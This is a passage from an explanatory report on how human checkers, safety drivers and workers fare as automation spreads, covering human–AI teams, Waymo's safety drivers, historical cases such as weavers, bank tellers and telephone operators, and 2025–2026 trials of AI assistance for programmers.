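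Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was similar. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task.

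Most of the experiments never tested AI alone, so only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone. In some experiments the better of the two was the person, so the figure of −0.35 does not measure the human contribution.

The two reviews are good evidence that when an AI is more accurate than people, letting people make the final decision often makes the result less accurate than the AI alone. They are weaker evidence against checkers who intervene only when something is clearly wrong. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which gave them many chances to overrule it when it was right. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, while a checker may be worth employing to catch the few that would be disastrous.

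People can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting bad advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2012 review that found clinicians deferring to automated advice even when it was wrong. A checker who does this catches none of the system's errors, and the employer may not find out until a patient is harmed.

### Human–computer teams in chess

In chess, people could still improve on computers' play for years after computers overtook them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Teams of people and computers in that period could also beat the strongest chess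 machines playing alone.

Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to how they used their computers. They were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at choosing which positions to analyse and at comparing the programs' suggestions. People were therefore still improving the computers' play at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory.

The advantage faded gradually during the 2010s as chess programs improved. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. This leaves a person very little room to improve on the program.

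The length of this period is a poor guide to other work because it depended on how fast chess programs were improving. Chess results are also unambiguous and easy to obtain. To find out whether the human partner still helps, anyone can have the team play the program a few hundred times, but an employer cannot run a similar test on legal advice.

### How Waymo removed the safety driver

Developers of self-driving cars test them with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car makes a mistake. One driverless taxi company removed its safety drivers, then had to bring them back for some roads.

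Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, found that people can be very bad at supervising automation. In 2013 it had employees try cars that drove themselves but needed the person to take over in difficult situations. Video showed employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Within days, Google gave up on offering customers this kind of partial automation and aimed for a car that would never need them to drive.

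Professional safety drivers can be inattentive too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The federal accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had left emergency braking to the safety driver, who was looking towards her phone until about one second before the crash. The investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

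Waymo removed its safety drivers in stages. In November 2017 it began driving cars near Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel (Korosec, 2017, *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*). New Atlas noted that every car still had a safety driver when Waymo launched its taxi service in late 2018. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), a few hundred selected customers began riding without one in summer 2019, and the driverless service opened to everyone in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Any single trip either had a safety driver or did not, but Waymo took almost three years to go from its first trips without one to a public driverless service in one city.

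### The staff who remain

California's first permits for driverless testing, in 2018, required a trained and licensed person to monitor each vehicle at all times, according to Streetsblog California's *Driverless Cars Are Coming to Silicon Valley* (2018). Waymo still employs people to help its cars remotely, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says they respond when a car requests help instead of watching it continuously, and that the car can reject their advice.

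In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Together they worked about 11,800 hours a week, and the cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of their time on average, whereas a taxi driver is occupied for the whole trip. Waymo has therefore replaced the driver in these cars and created a much smaller role for people who handle cases the car flags as uncertain.

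*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much these workers contribute. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Human help can thus cause errors as well as prevent them. Remote staff also will not catch a high-confidence error if the car contacts them only when its confidence is low.

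### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Benzinga's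 *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. The institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, with or without injuries, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Waymo's.

Both analyses compare AI alone with people alone. Neither measures how many of the remaining crashes a safety driver would prevent, but the break-even rule gives a minimum for what those crashes would have to cost to justify having one. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, the driver costs $2 million per million miles. Even a perfect safety driver could prevent only 0.67 injury crashes over that distance, so the average injury crash would have to cost about $3 million to justify the driver. Very few of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, so on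 city streets a safety driver is hard to justify by injuries alone.

Companies need far more driving to establish such a record than regulators require before a company can remove the safety driver. Under rules California approved in April 2026, a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about a 1% chance of a serious crash in 50,000 miles. A company would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its cars have fewer of them per mile than human drivers do. Companies therefore gather most of their evidence about rare accidents after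 they remove the safety driver.

Removing the driver also removes the person who would normally answer for a traffic offence. Under the same California rules, the police can cite the company when its car commits a moving violation, Sierra Daily News reported, and the company must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds.

### The return to safety drivers on freeways

Waymo began carrying members of the public on California freeways in November 2025. It paused these rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, then updated its software and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

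California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel and still provided more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

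Waymo's crash statistics could not show whether its freeway driving was safe, because their human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo said the incidents in the construction zone caused no collisions or injuries, so the regulator was acting on the risk to people working there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, to lift the restriction, the regulator wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

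Cars that run the same software are likely to share its weaknesses, whereas one taxi driver's mistake reveals little about other drivers. A single decision can therefore remove or restore the human checkers in thousands of cars at once. Waymo could put people back behind the wheel for testing because it still employed trained specialists. An employer that had dismissed its checkers years earlier, or let their skills fade, might have to stop the work while it found new ones.

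## What happened to jobs automated in the past

In older cases of automation, we can follow a job from the first machine to the last worker, or nearly the last. For each job, it is useful to know which tasks the machine took over, what people kept doing, when employment peaked, and how fast it then fell. For forecasting, it also matters what someone could have measured before employment began to fall.

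### Weavers and the power loom

In an article for the IMF (2015), Bessen writes that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Competition turned the savings into lower prices, and customers bought far more cloth.

A weaver who needs only 2% as much time per yard makes 50 times as much cloth, so factories had to sell more than 50 times as much for factory employment to rise. Some of that cloth replaced cloth that people had woven by hand, often at home, and a count of factory jobs doesn't include those weavers.

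As weaving was automated, weavers spent more of their time fixing mechanical faults and coordinating several looms, according to *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025). The paper describes this as typical of automation, which changes the tasks within a job long before it eliminates the job.

Lasting employment did not bring better pay, at least in Britain. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) points out that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton textiles became one of the largest sectors of the British economy.

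Employment in the American cotton industry grew alongside automation for a century or more before it fell sharply. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and jobs*, attributes the reversal to demand, since people eventually had as much cloth as they wanted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts only about 13,900 Americans who set up and run knitting and weaving machines, and projects a fall to 12,000. Both imports and automation have reduced the number of these jobs.

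The amount of extra cloth people bought each time the price dropped would have been a better warning of job losses than labour per yard, which fell whether employment was growing or shrinking.

### Bank tellers, cash machines and phones

The first American cash machine opened at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Cash machines could eventually do the most common parts of a teller's job, paying out cash and taking deposits. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) puts the cost per transaction at 27 cents for the machine and $1.07 for the teller. Customers hesitated at first. When Citibank installed machines across its branches in 1977, a newspaper reporter in Queens found most people still queuing for a teller.

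The number of bank tellers grew even as cash machines spread. Between 1985 and 2002, cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000 and tellers from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife (2015). Over a longer period, the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* reports an increase in tellers from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010.

The usual explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. According to Autor, whom Oks quotes, the average branch employed over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, but cities had over 40% more branches. Tellers also spent more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

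These two changes do not quite account for growth in teller jobs. Two thirds as many tellers per branch, in 1.4 times as many branches, makes about 93% of the original number. Autor's figures are rounded, so the true result could be above or below 100%, but they are better at explaining why teller jobs survived than why the number rose. Autor also notes that deregulation encouraged banks to open branches. The evidence therefore does not establish the popular claim that cash machines created teller jobs.

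Teller employment began to fall after 2010, long after cash machines had become widespread. Customers could check balances and deposit cheques on a phone, and many stopped visiting branches. Branches per person peaked in 2009 and have fallen by nearly 30% since, according to Oks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 tellers in 2025, about 43% below the 2010 figure, a fall of roughly 4% a year. The bureau expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035. It attributes this to branch closures, mobile deposits, cash machines that can issue cards, and video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches.

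Oks wrote the essay in reply to J. D. Vance, the US vice president, who had said that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine appeared. Oks calls this wrong and cites a fall in full-time tellers from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. But Vance seems to be narrowly right on the bureau's total, since 339,200 is still more than the 1970 figure. The comparison leaves out a rise to 600,000 and a later fall of over 40%, as well as the rough doubling of the country's workforce.

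Two reasonable methods of forecasting bank teller jobs would have failed. A forecaster who compared ATMs with tellers task by task in the 1970s would have predicted heavy job losses some forty years too early, and one who looked at teller employment in 2010 would have concluded that the job was safe.

Testing machines on the tasks tellers still did would not have helped predict the decline in teller jobs either, because the jobs could decline without machines learning those tasks. Tellers could sell loans at the counter only if customers came to the branch. The number of branch visits per customer, which banks could count, would have been a better indicator.

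### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Fortune (2026) contrasts this forecast with one economist's figure of a 10% rise in the number of US radiologists in a decade.

The forecast had some basis in what computers could already do. A year earlier, Bessen's IMF article, *Toil and Technology*, had said that computers could diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. But a radiologist also reads many other kinds of scan for many conditions, advises other doctors and is responsible for the report. A program that finds tumours in breast X-rays leaves most of this work to a person.

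Rising employment shows that hospitals have not replaced radiologists, but it is much weaker evidence of how close they are to doing so. If the number of scans had doubled over the decade, 10% more radiologists would mean 45% less of a radiologist's time per scan. If the number of scans had also risen by 10%, AI would have saved no time. An observer would need to know the number of scans per radiologist and, above all, how many reports go out without a radiologist looking at the image.

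The number of radiologists also changes slowly because training takes so long. An American who started medical school when Hinton made the forecast would be finishing specialist training about now, and few established doctors leave a speciality because of a prediction. Falling demand would probably affect vacancies and pay several years before it reduced the number of radiologists.

### Telephone operators

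In the early twentieth century, American telephone operators, nearly all of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The operator who took a caller's request often passed it to a second, who completed the connection and might handle 800 to 1,000 calls an hour at busy times. Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of a rotary dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, which moved a series of switches until the circuit was complete.

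Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed nearly 3,000 American cities, 332 of which began converting to dial telephone service before the 1940 census. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but the changeover itself took only a few minutes. After a city's changeover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% and never recovered.

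After telephone companies automated local calls, operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries, emergencies and any customers who remained on manual service. This work was more complex, so it went to better-trained operators, who tended to be older. Automation eliminated the role of connecting local calls, but "telephone operator" remained an occupation in national statistics for decades.

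The effects on workers depended on when they entered the labour market. Young women who grew up after their city's telephone exchange was automated were as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial and restaurant work expanded. Feigenbaum and Gross matched women who were already operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods, and followed both groups to the next census. Operators in cities that automated were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who still had jobs had more often moved to lower-paying occupations.

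Forecasters at the time predicted the size of the local job losses about right. In 1917 engineers at AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, projected that mechanical switching would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 70% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross's estimate for young operators, which comes mostly from smaller cities, covers much the same range. The engineers could predict the losses this well because they knew exactly which task the equipment would take over and which operators did it.

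Workers also had some warning. Before a telephone company could convert an exchange, it had to get approval from regulators, issue new handsets and print new directories, and local newspapers reported the plans. Operator turnover ran as high as 40% a year. At that rate, if every operator was equally likely to leave, an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff two years before the changeover would have lost 64% of them by then, so a company could make most of the reduction without dismissals. Exchanges did need temporary operators to keep the switchboards running in the meantime.

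### Why AT&T took decades

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical telephone switching in 1889. He allegedly suspected that the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting calls meant for his business. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted its last exchange to dial, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

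The equipment's shortcomings explain only the first part of this delay. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that the equipment neither saved money nor improved service, and machines took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes much of the remaining delay to how AT&T had built its business around operators. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who had the wrong number. Telephone numbers in large cities began with the name of an exchange, which a caller could say to an operator but could not enter on a dial with only digits. AT&T eventually solved this by printing letters beside the digits. It also had to hire technicians, change its accounts, teach customers to dial and persuade the managers of its regional companies that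 the machines would work.

Market size also affected when telephone companies automated. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can form more than a billion pairs. Operators in big cities had to learn more exchanges and pass calls through more switchboards, and the cost of manual service rose faster than the number of customers. Mechanical switching removed this problem in cities but saved little in small towns, which didn't have it. AT&T therefore started with large markets and moved to smaller ones as the equipment improved and towns grew. Some independent companies instead installed automatic exchanges in rural areas, where paying someone to sit at a switchboard all night made little sense.

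The Depression and the Second World War interrupted the programme, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider them too short to account for the whole lag. In 1940, Congress was warned at hearings that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but the conversions took another 38 years.

More than twenty years earlier, the same company's engineers had accurately predicted how conversion would affect an exchange. The machine's effect on a workplace that adopted it was evidently much easier to predict than when the last workplace would adopt it.

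### Local switches and national curves

The number of operators in the telephone industry nationwide rose by about a third, from about 140,000 at the 1920 census to nearly 190,000 by 1930. During that decade, AT&T converted almost a third of its telephones to dial, and cities that changed over lost most of their young operators.

Both things happened because Americans were making many more calls. Let *d* be the share of telephones on dial service and *r* the share of operators that an exchange no longer needs once it has changed over. Compared with a fully manual network, the number of operators needed per call is then

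1 − *d* × *r*.

The table uses AT&T's dial shares and sets *r* at 75%, the middle of its engineers' projection.

| Year | Telephones on dial | Operators needed per call | Growth in calls that would keep employment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1919 | 0% | 100% | none |
| 1930 | 32% | 76% | 32% |
| 1940 | 60% | 55% | 82% |
| 1978 | 100% | 25% | 300% |

On this estimate, the telephone industry would have needed about 250,000 operators in 1930 if every exchange had still been manual. The number needed was probably higher, because AT&T converted large cities first and calls there took more work. Feigenbaum and Gross quote a 1930 warning that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities if it kept growing at the same rate.

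In the table, the number of telephone operators needed per call fell by 28% between 1930 and 1940, or about 3% a year, but no individual exchange declined at that rate. An exchange that was still manual in 1930 had roughly a 5% chance of converting each year, and when it did, a large majority of its operators' jobs disappeared at once.

The number of tellers fell at a similar pace for different reasons. Some branches gradually employed fewer tellers, while others closed and lost all of theirs at once. A national decline of 3% or 4% a year could therefore come from small cuts at every workplace or from complete replacement at a few.

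Data on separate workplaces can help show whether employers are replacing a whole role or machines are only helping people work faster. If employers are replacing the role site by site, some sites will have lost nearly everyone who did it and others almost no one, with few in between. If machines are only helping, staffing per unit of work should fall by more similar amounts everywhere. Researchers studying AI could look for the first pattern long before it made much difference to a national total.

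National employment in a job falls sooner after the first local replacements if employers automate at about the same time. AT&T had to rebuild each telephone exchange separately, whereas an AI company can release a new model to thousands of customers on the same day, much as Waymo could withdraw all its driverless cars from freeways at once. But those customers still have to redesign their billing, records and staffing, and AT&T took decades to make those changes.

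### Elevator operators and working horses

An elevator operator drove the car, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. Automatic controls could do all of this, leaving no task like the long-distance calls that kept some telephone operators employed. So when Bessen compared censuses, elevator operator was the only occupation whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation.

Each building could dismiss its elevator operators when the owner replaced the controls, so this was another change that happened suddenly in each place but spread slowly. The best early evidence would have been the buildings where passengers already rode without an operator.

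Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) lists elevator operators, icemen and travel agents as workers replaced by robots. Icemen do not really belong on that list, because no machine took over their deliveries. Households bought refrigerators and stopped needing ice delivered, much as bank customers with phones stopped needing to go to the counter.

Machines first increased the demand for working horses and then largely eliminated it. Railways created more work for horses in the nineteenth century because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the station. Lorries, cars and tractors then took over the short journeys and the field work. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

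The number of farm horses fell steeply, by almost 5% a year. Although each farm could sell its horses when it bought a tractor, farms as a whole took decades to switch.

The history of horses is a fair guide to what can happen to demand for a type of work, but not to what happens to the workers. A horse cannot learn a trade, move to a growing industry or negotiate over its working conditions. Its owner stops keeping it once its work is worth less than its feed and stabling, whereas a person can take a lower wage, though only down to what they need to live on. Owners also decide how many horses to breed, so the number of horses fell along with demand, while displaced workers remain in the labour market and vote.

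### Call centres

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve audience that some categories of job would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the clearest example, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. The data since then are mixed.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call center headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a loss of about 2% a year. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent showed the largest fall.

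The decline in call-centre employment started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing alone is weak evidence that chatbots caused it, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two used to rise and fall together. Since the launch of ChatGPT, other office jobs have continued to grow while call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk, which a general slowdown in hiring would not explain.

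The Philippines seems to be an exception. J. C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, reports in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the country's contact-centre and business-process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing nearly 4% to 1.68 million.

Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine segment includes back-office work as well as calls, and its figures stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest part of the global decline. Companies may also be cutting support staff in rich countries and sending some of the remaining work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when AI makes language less of a barrier. In that case, AI could increase employment in the Philippines while reducing it in Britain or the United States.

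Punongbayan warns that the Philippine total does not prove that AI has displaced nobody, since hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects an overambitious plan. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also be discouraging clients from expanding in the Philippines.

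Some individual companies have made much larger changes than the global average. Fortune reported that the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 support roles while Philippine employment was still growing. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes several firms that moved too early, dismissing their call-centre staff and rehiring them soon afterwards. It puts the price of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and a few cents with AI, so employers have a strong reason to try again when the systems improve.

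The fall of 5.3% could therefore reflect very different situations. If the number of calls stayed the same, every call centre might have cut one worker in twenty, or one centre in twenty might have replaced its entire staff. Knowing what share of calls AI resolves without a person at each company would help distinguish these cases. Companies have that information, but national statistics do not include it.

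Former call-centre workers in middle-income countries have fared somewhat like the telephone operators of the 1920s. According to Revelio Labs, about one in nine of those who change jobs moves up into work such as technical support or software, typically for 7–13% more pay. Half take another office, sales or customer service job, and most of them take a pay cut.

### What the famous cases leave out

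The last column of this table comes with the benefit of hindsight.

| Job | What machines took over | What people kept | Employment | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers | 98% of the labour per yard | Repairs, minding several looms | Grew for a century or more, then fell sharply | Lower prices adding fewer sales |
| Bank tellers | Cash and deposits, then the need for a branch | Sales, complex requests | Down about 43% from 2010 to 2025 | Fewer branch visits |
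| Radiologists | Reading some scans | Other scans, advice, responsibility | Up about 10% in a decade | Reports that no radiologist has checked |
| Telephone operators | Connecting local calls | Long-distance calls, enquiries, emergencies | Still growing from 1920 to 1930; young operators down 50–80% after each local changeover | Two to three years of preparation |
| Elevator operators | The whole job | Nothing | Occupation gone by 2010 | Buildings without operators |
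| Working horses | Transport and field work | Very little | Down almost nine-tenths from the 1910s to 1960 | Farms working without horses |
| Call-centre agents | Some enquiries | Calls that AI cannot resolve | Down 5.3% since December 2023 | Share of calls resolved by AI alone |

These seven cases are a small sample and not a random one, because people remember them for the point they make. Bank tellers became a favourite example because the outcome was surprising, and much of the retelling stopped near the peak in teller employment. Oks notes that economists and commentators were spreading the story in the 2010s, just as that employment began to fall. Any job that is still growing under partial automation can serve as a reassuring example until it starts to shrink, and radiologists may or may not follow the same pattern.

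Whether an industry appears to have gained or lost jobs depends as much on when the count starts as on when it ends. Bessen observes that the American textile, steel and car industries have spent more decades gaining jobs than losing them. A count that starts when a factory industry is young will tend to show this, because it includes the years when the product was new and leaves out the craftsmen the factories displaced.

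Lists of vanished occupations err in the opposite direction, making full replacement look rarer than it is. Elevator operators are famous partly because so few other occupations have vanished. But statisticians count occupations, each of which can include several of the roles employers hire for. The young women who connected local telephone calls lost all of that work, while telephone operator remained a listed occupation. Many other roles have probably disappeared within occupations that still exist.

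Researchers also favour cases with clean data. Feigenbaum and Gross chose telephone operators partly because the changeovers were discrete and easy to date, and they describe the abrupt displacement of a major occupation as rare. A role that many firms phase out gradually, each in its own way, is harder to study and makes a less interesting story, so the best-documented replacements are probably more sudden than the typical one.

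Most of these machines also had a narrow and nearly fixed set of abilities. A power loom could not repair itself and a dial exchange could not answer an enquiry, so people kept those tasks until someone invented a different machine. AI developers release new versions of the same general-purpose systems every few months, and each version can improve at the tasks that people have moved into. Office work will therefore probably not see the century of growth that weavers had. AT&T's experience may be a better guide, because an employer that wants to hand a role to AI still has to separate it from everything else the business does.

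## What trials of AI assistance have found

Historical cases don't show what would have happened without the machine, but researchers can estimate how much AI improves people's performance by giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

### How researchers measure uplift

In the simplest trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the first developers to adopt AI had been far more productive than their colleagues even beforehand. A direct comparison of the two groups would have counted that existing difference as an effect of AI.

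Participants assigned to work without AI can usually still use the internet. Search engines now display AI answers, so researchers have to block these as well as the chatbots. The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. AI may help people finish sooner but leave worse documentation, or help them get further with a task they still fail to complete.

Results also depend on workers' skill and experience. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which AI made customer support agents 15% more productive on average, and the least skilled about 36%. Programming seems to show the opposite pattern. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a study of roughly 160,000 developers, which found that less experienced programmers used AI most but that experienced ones gained from it. Novices have more room to improve, but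 they are also worse at spotting AI's mistakes. *Position* also cites an experiment in which management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its ability were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those who worked without it.

Trials of dangerous capabilities therefore screen participants carefully. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared an unreleased model to internet access. More than 2,000 people registered. The researchers checked each person's knowledge of the subject, tried to balance experience with AI across the groups, and ended up with 527 usable teams.

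### Trials with programmers

The first large trials tested tools that suggest code as a developer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave such a tool to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, give or take about 20 percentage points.

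A smaller trial of more capable tools found that they slowed people down. Between February and June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that the developers thought AI had sped them up. People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up therefore deserve little trust.

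The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In August that year, METR began a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true gains were probably larger because of the developers and tasks the trial left out.

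More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, so all ten take 76 hours instead of 100. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, although the saving across all ten is 24%.

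*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and people. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the raw data, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure.

METR also had trouble measuring how long each task took, because a developer may start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

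### A company that set out to double its output

Company records cover longer periods and don't require anyone to give up AI. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by how many *pull requests* (sets of proposed changes to a program) each engineer got accepted.

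The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%, after removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The gain is less certain because developers chose when to start. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

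The change in human checking matters more for the question of replacement. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and 32% had no human review, so at least about 22% were labelled as AI-authored and had no human review. The developers who submitted them may still have read the code, so the AI did not necessarily complete the work unaided, but the company had dropped the second human check on almost a third of its changes.

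The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Either human reviewers had been catching few errors that would have led to reversals, or the automated reviewers caught them too. Reversals are a crude measure, though, and can miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company's target was based on the number of accepted changes, so it reflected the extra output but not the loss of human review.

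### More code, but not as many more releases

Writing code is only one stage in producing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. Many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately, so the study compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

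The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting all three, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
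| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the changes and prepare the release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work.

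To see what 0.25 implies, suppose software needs two equally important inputs, code (*x*) and the human work of finishing it (*y*), both starting at 1. Then

output = ((*x*⁻³ + *y*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

| Increase in AI's productivity | Output if AI only writes code | Output if AI also does the finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 2 |
| 2.8 times | 1.24 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 10 |
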